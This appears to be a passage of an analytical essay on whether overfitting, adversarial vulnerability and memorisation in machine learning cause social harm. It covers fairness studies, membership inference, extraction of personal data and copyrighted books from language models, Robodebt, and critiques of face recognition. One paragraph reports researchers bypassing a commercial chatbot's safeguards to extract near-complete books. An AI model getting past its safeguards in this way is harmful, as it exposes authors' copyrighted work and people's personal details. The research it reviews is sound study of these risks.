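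Adversarial training also lowers average accuracy, which might have explained the larger differences between classes, so Xu and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes of random points, one more widely scattered than the other. The boundary that best resists attacks lies closer to the scattered class than the best ordinary boundary does, so it causes more mistakes on that class and fewer on the compact one, even when nobody attacks. The researchers proposed a training method that gives more weight to the classes with the worst results. Others have proposed remedies too, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) described the results as still unsatisfactory.

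Xu and colleagues suggest that a robustly trained face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but their experiments used images of objects, animals and house numbers. Ethnic groups would not normally be the labels in a face-recognition system, so the differences between image classes don't show which group would do worse, or whether any would. Showing harm would also require evidence that someone attacks the system and that the people it misidentifies suffer as a result.

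### Predictions that depend on chance

Two equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. If each is right 80% of the time and they never make the same mistake, they disagree about 40% of people. Such disagreement comes partly from differences between training samples, so overfitting can affect individuals in ways that an average error rate does not show.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regression models on different random samples of training data from COMPAS, a data set that researchers use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but only about half predicted that another person would.

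The researchers call the probability that two of the models agree about a person "self-consistency". If B₀ models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, and B is their total number, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 100 models, an even split gives a self-consistency of 0.495, and a 90–10 split gives 0.82. When Cooper and colleagues used random forests instead of logistic regression, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that more than about 18% of the models gave a different prediction from the majority. Nearly a quarter had a value close to 0.5, so a model picked at random was about equally likely to give them either prediction.

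Comparing racial groups would not have revealed this, because self-consistency was almost identical across them. But in a set of census records, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' votes and made no prediction when too many models disagreed. Error rates differed little between groups in nearly every data set they tried. On COMPAS, the rates at which white and non-white people were wrongly predicted to reoffend differed by only about 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers argue that earlier studies often found larger differences because they relied on a few models whose error rates varied by chance. Their results weaken some of the evidence for unfairness between groups but add evidence that individuals get arbitrary predictions.

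Declining to predict also avoided many mistakes. In the census data, predictions for the people left out would have been wrong nearly 40% of the time, compared with 17% for an average single model on everyone. But somebody still has to decide those cases, and human decisions can be inconsistent too.

The link to harm is plausible, but Cooper and colleagues did not test it. They trained their own models on research data and did not examine criminal sentences or loans that depended on them. Their main methods were simpler than deep learning, so arbitrariness is not unique to neural networks. If a court relied on one such model without question, a person could be treated differently only because the developer had drawn a different training sample.

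### How overfitting exposes training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful if, for example, everyone in the data has the same illness. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attacker's advantage as the share of members the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members.

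Overfitting gives an attacker an advantage in guessing whether a record was in the training data, because the model behaves differently on records it was trained on. In the simplest case, the attacker sees only whether the model's answer is right. If the model is right more often on its training data, a right answer is weak evidence that the record was in that data. The advantage from this evidence equals the generalisation gap, which is about 14 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels. If half the records were from the training data, the attacker would guess correctly 57% of the time instead of 50%.

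However, a small generalisation gap does not guarantee privacy. Feldman shows that the expected gap equals the average memorisation across the training examples. With a million examples, a gap of 1 percentage point could mean that the model has memorised 10,000 of them completely and the other 990,000 not at all. The gap is therefore a poor measure of the privacy risk to the people in those 10,000 examples.

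Yeom and colleagues also proved that a malicious developer could build a model that predicts well on new data and still reveals who was in the training set. Leakage can increase without tampering. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved in *Parameters or Privacy* that adding parameters makes membership inference easier in one kind of linear regression with more parameters than examples. Stronger regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting, also made it easier in this setting. Fitting the training data exactly may therefore harm privacy even when it does not harm predictions.

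Differential privacy limits the risk directly. Yeom and colleagues prove that no attacker's advantage can exceed e^ε − 1, where ε is the privacy setting, not a perturbation budget. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 10.5 percentage points.

### Personal details in language models

Reproducing someone's details is a more direct disclosure than revealing that their record was in the training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether Pythia models would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from their public training data. Given the text before each item, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% exactly. The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model's rate was about 20% for email addresses and 14% for IP addresses, but only 3% to 5% for phone numbers.

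Some of these results may be guesses rather than memories. If a page names a person and their employer, a model may be able to work out the email address from the usual format. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) accounted for such hints when testing other models in 32 languages. The largest model they tested reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. When it got an email address right, the preceding text already contained, on average, 90% of the address in some form, compared with 50% when it got one wrong. When the researchers counted only cases with few hints, success fell to nearly zero.

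The two studies used different models and data, so the second does not show that all of the first study's results were guesses. Hints are a less obvious explanation for IP addresses, which cannot be inferred from a person's name, although a page may list several similar addresses. Still, Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints, so their 13.6% is better read as a rate of reproduction than of memorisation.

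Even a low rate can affect many people. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pythia training data contain 12.6 million email addresses, and 1% of those would be 126,000. But both studies measured what models can output under test conditions, and neither documented anyone being harassed or defrauded as a result. Some of the details were already public on the web.

### Copyrighted books

For books, too, a low average can hide extreme cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a large collection of books, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A model that memorised six books in a thousand completely and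 nothing of the others would also average 0.6%.

The table shows how much of two other books the models could reproduce word for word, one short passage at a time, when given the text just before each passage. The last two columns count the passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% and at least 50%, respectively.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
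| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

These figures are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers applied the same test to books published after the Llama models' training, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations. The figures may be too low, because *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that exact matching misses passages with small changes.

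Commercial chatbots have safeguards against such copying, but these did not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two of the books after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 77% and 70% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced only 4% of it. These figures may not apply to the newer models that companies have since released.

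Some higher estimates are unreliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that further training could make models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, while researchers usually require about 37. The models also generated roughly 100 times as much text as the book contained, from detailed summaries that could give away its wording. Cooper accepts that the paper found some genuine copying, in passages up to hundreds of words long, but says the 85–90% figure is invalid. He wrote the critique after people involved in copyright cases asked him about using the paper as evidence.

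Cooper distinguishes between memorisation (what a model stores), extraction (what it outputs) and market substitution (people using the output instead of buying the original). The experiments are strong evidence of memorisation and extraction for certain books, but they do not measure market substitution.

Courts may treat copying as an injury even without lost sales. Ahmed and colleagues report that in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court found that both the text a model has memorised and the text it outputs can infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. Two American courts had found that training a model can be fair use, within limits. The judges in both cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' output.

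### A health algorithm with the wrong target

A model can harm people even if it predicts its target well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

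The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 worth of care and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, only $6,000. Even a perfect prediction of cost would rank the first patient higher, although both need the same help.

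Neither overfitting nor adversarial vulnerability explains this. More data of the same kind would have helped the algorithm predict costs, and a test on held-back patients would have shown that its predictions were accurate. The test would not have revealed the problem, because its labels were also costs.

Unlike the benchmark studies, this study links the model to a real decision about patients. It covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The same article reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

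### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused widespread harm, though it did not use a learned model. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to claim back supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a period. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that this method gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law.

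If a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half, averaging turns this into $1,000 for every fortnight. The student appears to have had undeclared income while on benefits, and may get a bill for benefits they were entitled to. The method works for people with steady earnings, but The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that many recipients, especially students, did not have steady earnings.

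The government had considered using AI. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the national science agency's data specialists warned that the data might not be good enough, and the government chose a rigid set of rules instead. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) recounts that, in one phase of the scheme, the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people. Officials therefore issued debts based on wrong or misused data without reviewing those debts.

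The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's finding that the scheme made many people feel like criminals and traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

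Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, argued in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that the scheme applied human decisions at scale and involved no AI. He is right about the cause, but AI would not necessarily have prevented the harm. A model trained to reproduce averaged debts would have repeated the error, much as the health algorithm repeated unequal spending.

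### Would the harm remain without the weakness?

Neither overfitting nor adversarial vulnerability was necessary for the harms caused by Robodebt or by a health algorithm that favoured patients on whom health systems spend more. The algorithm would still have favoured those patients if it had not overfitted and had resisted every attack. Robodebt used no learned model, so it had neither weakness.

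Memorisation, by contrast, is close to necessary for a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, since it could hardly do so by chance. Once a user gets the model to output the passage, that output is itself a disclosure or a copy, even if no institution acts on a prediction. How much it hurts someone still depends on what the text contains and what people do with it.

Unequal and arbitrary predictions fall between these cases. Overfitting can produce both, and they become harmful when somebody acts on them. But errors can fall mostly on one group for other reasons. Robodebt's averaging, for example, was most wrong for people with irregular earnings. So this pattern alone doesn't show that overfitting is to blame. The evidence of harm from adversarial vulnerability is weaker still, because none of these studies identifies a person harmed by an attack.

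The remedy depends on the cause. Filtering personal details out of training data could reduce disclosures, and adding examples from a small group could reduce errors for its members. The health algorithm needed a different target, and Robodebt needed a lawful way to calculate income and officials who would check each debt before sending a notice.

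## Do broad claims about AI's effect on society follow from these weaknesses?

Broad claims about AI's effect on society do not follow from overfitting or adversarial vulnerability alone. They need further premises about who uses a model, for what purpose, and whether the people affected can object. Some critics conclude that AI encourages authoritarian politics or makes culture more uniform. Others argue that optimising any measure too well makes things worse, or that protecting face recognition from attack can hurt the people being watched. The face recognition argument is the narrowest and most convincing, and the harm it describes comes from a system's robustness rather than its fragility.

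We can test these arguments by asking, as we did for Robodebt and the health algorithm, whether the harm would remain if the model were accurate on new data and nobody could fool it. If it would, the cause is more likely to be the model's target or what people do with its output. "Accurate" here means only that the model predicts its labels correctly, and the labels may not measure what matters.

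### Fragility and authoritarian politics

The broadest claim comes from Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. McQuillan (2022), in *Resisting AI*, argues that the net effect of applied AI is to amplify existing inequalities and injustices, on the way to algorithmic authoritarianism. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Deep learning reduces situations to numbers, finds correlations instead of causes, and fails unexpectedly when conditions change.
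2. Institutions short of money use it to rank people and ration services.
3. Most of the harm falls on marginalised people, whom institutions already watch most closely.
4. Sorting people into categories suits political movements that blame social problems on particular groups.
5. AI therefore deepens social divisions and makes authoritarian responses to a crisis easier to accept.

McQuillan writes of "resonances" between AI's operations and the conditions in which fascism grows. He does not say that AI is fascist, and he explicitly denies a deterministic link between the two. He acknowledges that some of his cases involve older algorithms that are not machine learning, and he includes them because he wants to stop dangerous tendencies before they fully develop.

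The technical premise is partly right. In *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (openDemocracy, 2019), McQuillan mentions image classifiers that confidently label an overturned school bus a snow plough. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), McQuillan warns that machine learning treats its environment as fixed and performs poorly when the distribution shifts, as the COVID-19 X-ray models did. But McQuillan overstates the problem in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023) by writing that statistics "completely leaves out outliers". Large networks can fit every training example, including the rare ones, which sometimes helps them with rare cases.

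McQuillan writes that AI's brittleness "overwhelmingly" harms people who are already marginalised. One plausible mechanism is that automated systems check these people more often. Suppose an automated welfare check wrongly accuses 10% of the families it examines, whatever their background, and it examines 40% of poor families but only 5% of others. It would then wrongly accuse 4% of poor families and 0.5% of others, although it is equally accurate for both. However, a collection of cases cannot establish that harm is distributed this unevenly.

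The cases also involve several causes. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an essay adapted from the book, describes NarxCare, which scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. It has counted drugs prescribed for sick pets as their owners' medicine, and patients with painful conditions have been refused painkillers. Better data would prevent that error. McQuillan reports that past sexual abuse has also been used to predict addiction. Even if that prediction is accurate, refusing people painkillers because they were abused harms them.

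ShotSpotter, another of McQuillan's examples, uses microphones and algorithms to detect gunshots in American cities, and a human analyst decides whether to send the police. He worries that officers arrive expecting to find someone armed. A more accurate system would send them on fewer needless visits, but a correct alert would make them just as tense. His examples from the pandemic don't depend on AI. British guidelines gave people with learning disabilities lower priority for ventilators, and some doctors sent disabled people blanket do-not-resuscitate notices. These cases may show that institutions value some lives less than others, but they don't show that deep learning is the cause.

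Judging by a summary from Co-liberative Computing, the book's chapter on fragility also combines different problems. It covers self-driving cars that fail to recognise a tow truck, models that exploit shortcuts, and the use of insurance claims to measure health risk. The first two are failures of prediction. The third is a badly chosen target, as in the health algorithm that predicted costs, and a model can predict such a target perfectly.

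The step from sorting people to authoritarian politics is the least clear, because "resonance" could mean that AI makes authoritarian policies more likely, or only that AI and authoritarian movements both sort people into groups. That similarity alone would imply nothing about AI's effects. McQuillan seems to intend the first meaning, a causal claim that evidence could support or refute, since he writes that AI could help to normalise certain responses to social instability.

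Reviewers disagree about how well McQuillan supports his claim. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023), in a review of *Resisting AI*, consider the link between AI and fascism tenuous and find the book's technical and political analyses disconnected. They think McQuillan rarely goes beyond older critiques of bureaucracy. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in another review, finds the arguments persuasive but thinks McQuillan is too quick to dismiss the law. At the time of the review, Meta had not launched its social network Threads in the European Union, which Cabello Fernández-Delgado believes was largely because it feared privacy lawsuits. If he is right, a technology's effect depends heavily on institutions that can restrain it as well as abuse it.

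McQuillan's essays show that his main objection would apply even to a perfect model. In openDemocracy, he writes that people usually object to false positives, but that the underlying problem is a system that ranks people as deserving or undeserving. In *Non-Fascist AI* (2019), he grants that AI can recognise faces as well as people can, but still objects to its use. In the 2021 chapter, he objects that face recognition not only seems to work less well on people of colour but also imposes racial categories on them.

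An accurate and robust model would prevent some of the harms he describes, such as the confusion over pets' medicine, but an institution could still use its correct predictions to ration help. The fragility of these models therefore supports some of his examples, while his political conclusion depends mainly on his claims about austerity, classification and power.

### Compression and a more uniform culture

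In *How a Machine Learns and Fails*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2019) makes a different argument, based on what statistical models leave out. He argues that training loses rare categories because it compresses a large collection of data into a much smaller model, and that a model built from past data cannot recognise or produce anything truly new. Because companies and governments use such models to classify and govern people, he concludes that machine learning's main effect on society is cultural and social normalisation, in which deviations from the norm tend to disappear.

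Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) illustrate the compression in *The Nooscope manifested* by comparing the 150 gigabytes of images in ImageNet with the 92 megabytes of Inception v3, a network trained on it. The network is about 1,600 times smaller, so it must lose most of the detail in the photographs, but it needn't lose the rare cases. Specifying one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so the labels of 1.28 million training images take about 13 million bits. The network's file has about 736 million bits, more than 50 times as many. Networks of this kind can fit almost all of ImageNet's training labels even when the labels are random.

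Pasquinelli also describes overfitting inaccurately in places. He writes that a model which has learned its training data too well recognises only exact matches and misses close similarities. But the CIFAR-10 network that fitted every training image still correctly labelled at least 86% of new images, none of which exactly matched a training image.

A note in Pasquinelli's 2019 essay confuses underfitting with overfitting. It calls underfitting "a sort of machine apophenia", apophenia being the human tendency to see meaningful patterns in random data. But learning patterns from noise is overfitting, while an underfitted model misses patterns that are there. The confusion matters in practice because the usual remedy for underfitting, a more flexible model, can make overfitting worse. Pasquinelli may have had a real phenomenon in mind, since ordinary classifiers do confidently assign images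 of noise to classes such as "cat". But they also classify normal photographs accurately, so underfitting doesn't explain these errors. The 2020 paper correctly describes underfitting as a failure to detect meaningful patterns.

The two essays explain adversarial attacks as exploiting what a model has never seen. An altered image is almost certainly absent from the training data, but attackers do not need to know what is missing, because they can follow the gradient of the loss. The patterns they add are also not always new to the network, as the experiment with apparently mislabelled images showed.

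Pasquinelli and Joler rightly note that adversarial examples often transfer between models, and they infer that all machine learning seems to share a weakness. Measured transfer rates vary too much to show this, and some are below 10%. They also call the adversarial example the *sabot* of the age of AI, after the wooden shoe associated with sabotage, and describe the logical limit of machine learning as a political one. The comparison fits people who deliberately evade surveillance, but it does not show that a classifier's mistake about a panda has any political meaning.

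These errors do not refute the conclusion about culture, which depends more on how models treat rare cases and new ones. The hair-colour networks' mistakes on blond men support Pasquinelli on rare cases, but Feldman's work suggests that memorising can help a model with them. Pasquinelli is also right that models often fail in unfamiliar conditions. His stronger claim, that machine learning can only improvise within the categories of its training data, is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026.

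Pasquinelli also connects normalisation with the statistical technique of regression, which is named after Francis Galton's finding that children's heights tend to be closer to the average than their parents' heights. Suppose a parent is 10 cm taller than average and the best prediction for the child is 5 cm above average. Predictions made this way vary only half as much as the parents' heights, but the children's actual heights can vary as much as their parents' did. Predictions close to the average make people more average only if someone acts on them, for example by offering everyone products designed for the predicted person.

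One of Pasquinelli's examples shows how a model's errors can affect society. People change their pronunciation and flatten their intonation to make voice-recognition software work. The software's errors cause this normalisation, so software that worked for every accent would remove the pressure. Better models would not fix the problem in some of his other examples. He mentions a language model, trained on news articles, that completed the comparison "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The model may have captured the associations in those articles quite accurately, and someone who used it to choose job advertisements could reinforce the stereotype even if the model made no prediction errors.

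### Overfitting as a general law

In a November 2022 post on *Jascha's blog*, Sohl-Dickstein compares overfitting to what happens in schools and economies. He starts from Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He then proposes a strong version, in which optimising the measure too effectively makes the thing it was meant to measure worse than if nobody had optimised the measure.

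In his account, training optimises a proxy, the loss on the training data, because nobody can optimise performance on new data directly. Both improve at first, but eventually performance on new data gets worse while the proxy keeps improving. Institutions pursue proxies too, such as exam results in place of education, so he expects that as they become more efficient, their real goals will also suffer. He worries about AI because it could quickly make almost every task more efficient.

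Sohl-Dickstein presents this as an analogy worth developing rather than an established theory. He describes his blog as a place for ideas "too weird, incomplete, or off-topic" for an academic paper, and he says his social examples may be facile.

Even in machine learning, the strong law holds only some of the time. It describes robust overfitting well, but longer ordinary training did much less harm on ImageNet and no visible harm on CIFAR-10. Sohl-Dickstein points out that making a model much larger often prevents the harm, but he adds that it would be a terrible idea to try the same remedy on institutions by making them ever better at pursuing the wrong goal.

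The analogy also combines two gaps that need different remedies. Suppose we could measure a system's loss on the real goal in the same units as its training and test loss. Then

loss on the real goal − training loss = (test loss − training loss) + (loss on the real goal − test loss).

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which more training data usually shrinks. The second is the difference between the chosen measure and what people want. A school system could predict every pupil's exam result perfectly and still teach badly, and data on another million exam results would not improve the teaching.

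El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether optimising a measure backfires depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help achieve the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm.

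An example shows why the tail matters. Suppose school quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a ministry rewards schools with high exam scores. If each score equals the school's quality plus noise drawn from the same bell curve, a school that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1 and a school that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so rewarding higher scores always selects better schools on average.

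Now suppose that 999 schools in 1,000 have scores that exactly match their quality, while the other one drills its pupils for the exam. Drilling adds 10 to a school's score but lowers its expected quality to −1. If the ministry rewards every school that scores above 2, the measure works well, and the winners' average quality is about 2.2. If it rewards only schools that score above 6, the measure backfires. Nearly all the winners then drill their pupils, and the winners' average quality is about −1, worse than if the ministry had chosen schools at random.

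Another difference between a school and a data set is that teachers change what they teach when a test has consequences, whereas fitting a polynomial to Bishop's ten points did not change the points. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* builds on earlier work that identified at least four mechanisms behind the law. A remedy for one may not work for another. For example, holding back some test questions can reveal whether pupils have memorised answers, but not whether a school has dropped music to make time for mathematics.

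The harm a proxy does may also depend on what else people pursue. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) agree with Sohl-Dickstein that over-optimisation becomes harmful, but argue that a diverse and changing set of proxies limits the damage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if every player in an evolving population chooses rock, a player who always chooses paper will take over, and the population can cycle through the three moves without improving. A diverse population forces players to find better strategies. Likewise, a school that answers to inspectors, parents and employers as well as an exam board has less to gain from drilling pupils for exams. Their examples come from brains, genes and human groups, so the argument suggests where to look in a school system but doesn't show how much diversity would be enough.

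Accuracy and robustness would not remove this harm and might increase it, because a model that predicts exam results perfectly helps a school find the pupils whose scores are easiest to raise. The harm comes from the gap between the measure and the goal, together with strong pressure to raise the measure. Overfitting is a useful comparison for understanding that gap, but it does not cause bad schooling.

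### Making face recognition harder to fool

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that removing adversarial vulnerability, which researchers usually treat as a defect, can hurt people. Its example is face recognition. The argument starts from James C. Scott's idea that states make people "legible" by recording complicated local lives in a standard form that officials can monitor from the centre. Face recognition does this to crowds, at a scale no human staff could manage.

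People subject to face recognition often have no say in its use and no practical way to opt out. When Albert and colleagues wrote, anyone who wanted to leave Clearview AI's database had to send the company a picture of their government identification. For them, fooling the system may be one of the few defences available. The system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a change that prevents one from evading it also prevents the other. Making face recognition more robust can therefore help an authoritarian government suppress dissent.

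Defending a system against adversarial attacks can help a government repress peaceful opponents. This happens if the government uses face recognition against them, they have a working method of evading it, and the defence stops that method. Albert and colleagues say that authoritarian use of face recognition already does harm, and they cite reporting on how China has used it to profile a minority.

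Their argument about evasion is weaker. They imagine an arms race in which protesters move from masks to specially patterned clothing and then to 3D-printed glasses, and the state responds each time, eventually by recognising people by their irises or their walk. They admit that this may seem speculative and far-fetched. Attacks on physical objects often fail against commercial systems, as the tests with altered road signs showed. If patterned glasses do not reliably fool the cameras in use, making those cameras more robust does little to reduce the wearers' ability to avoid recognition.

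Altering a digital picture is more practical. Albert and colleagues suggest that photographers could alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software cannot identify the people in them. The photographer controls every pixel and needn't worry about lighting or angles. But the attack has to work on a system the photographer has probably never seen, and the picture may stay online for years while recognition systems improve.

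Other attacks can also serve the public. A membership inference attack could show that a company trained its system on someone's photograph, which might help that person sue. Extracting information from a secret credit model might reveal that it relies on race or gender. Defences against these attacks can protect the public too. A hospital that blocks membership inference keeps outsiders from learning who was in its patient data. Whether a defence is good therefore depends on whose data it protects and from whom.

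*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined whether researchers consider this, using 91 papers on adversarial machine learning from NeurIPS 2020, a leading conference that required papers to discuss their broader impact. Of the 88 papers with such a statement, 62 treated robustness as desirable in itself and 11 did not. Attackers were presented as bad and defenders as good in 38, while 8 rejected that view. The remaining statements were unclear on each question.

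This is good evidence that the papers seldom discussed beneficial attacks, but weaker evidence of what their authors believed. Most of the statements mainly repeated their papers' conclusions, so the authors may have given the question little thought. The researchers who classified the statements also had a view to defend, although at least two of them read each paper and they settled disagreements by discussion.

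### When errors protect people

Critics who object to fragility and critics who object to power may both oppose the same system, but they disagree about what would improve it. Suppose that police cameras scan 100,000 people, 100 of whom are on a list of peaceful protest organisers. A fragile system finds half of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A perfect system makes no mistakes:

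| System | Organisers identified | Bystanders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 50 | 999 |
| Accurate and robust | 100 | 0 |

The perfect system is better for the 999 bystanders but worse for the 50 organisers whom the fragile system missed. People who object to wrongful stops should welcome it, but not people who object to the government tracking its opponents. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on what happens to each group after the cameras flag them, which no one can learn by measuring the model.

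The objections about errors and power also call for different remedies. Better data, tests on each group and adversarial training address errors. Concerns about power call for limits on who may use a system and for what. Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors refuse customers with poor human-rights records and not help governments harden systems against protesters. They concede that similar voluntary measures have had difficulty stopping abuses of commercial spyware.

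Critics whose real concern is power also take a risk when they argue from AI's technical weaknesses. If a city bans face recognition only because it makes more mistakes on people with darker skin, the reason for the ban disappears once the error rates are equal. A ban based on the right to protest without being tracked would not depend on how accurate the system is.

### Can we judge a technology apart from its institutions?

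Critics can object that imagining a perfect model is misleading because it treats the model as separate from the institution that uses it. McQuillan makes this point at the start of *Resisting AI*, where he defines AI as a layered arrangement of technology, institutions and ideology, and says we cannot separate the calculations in the code from the social context in which people apply them. Pasquinelli similarly warns that an account of AI's limits may be inaccurate if it separates the technical limits from the social ones.

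A model's accuracy is measured against labels that an institution chooses. If a welfare agency labels every unpaid debt "fraud", a detector that matches those labels perfectly can still flag honest people. Technology also affects what institutions can do. No police force could compare every face in a city with a list by hand, so face recognition can be a cause of mass surveillance even if it never makes an error. If a harm would occur even with a perfect model, the model's errors are not a necessary cause of it, but the technology may still be a cause.

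But the objection doesn't justify inferring social harm from technical weakness. If a model's effects depend on the whole arrangement around it, we can learn even less about them by measuring the model alone. McQuillan's broad definition also weakens the inference. He extends his argument to any computing system that offers statistical optimisation as a solution to social problems, and the more systems it covers, the less it can rely on traits peculiar to deep learning. Some of his cases are not machine learning. Robodebt, for example, used no learned model, so it is evidence about automated bureaucracy rather than about neural networks.

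Even when a model and the institution using it produce an effect together, researchers can still study their contributions separately. They can keep an institution's rules the same while it replaces a model, or compare institutions that use the same model under different rules. The updated sepsis model, for instance, produced quite different rates of false alarms in four health systems. Such comparisons can also reveal effects that appear only when a particular model is combined with a particular policy, which a claim about "resonance" should predict.

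### What evidence would support these claims?

Each of the broad claims would need evidence from outside the laboratory:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fragile models mostly harm marginalised people | Wrong decisions cause more harm per person in marginalised groups, and the difference is larger than under the caseworkers or software the models replaced |
| AI encourages authoritarian policies | Agencies that adopt AI become more punitive than similar agencies that do not, and the change follows the adoption |
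| Machine learning makes culture more uniform | Speech, writing or art becomes less varied among people who use such systems than among similar people who do not |
| Optimising a measure too well damages the goal | As pressure to raise the measure grows, an independent measure of the goal rises at first, then falls below its starting point |
| Making face recognition robust hurts the people it watches | A method of evasion works on a system in use, stops working after an upgrade, and the authorities then identify and punish more peaceful protesters |

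Simply comparing an agency before and after it adopts AI could mislead. An agency that has already decided to cut benefits may buy the software for that purpose, and the cuts would then follow even if the software didn't cause them. If a government introduces the same system in different regions at different times for reasons unrelated to policy, such as the installer's schedule, researchers can compare regions that have it with regions still waiting for it. They would also need to record how many decisions the system got wrong, because more correct refusals and more mistaken ones would support different arguments.
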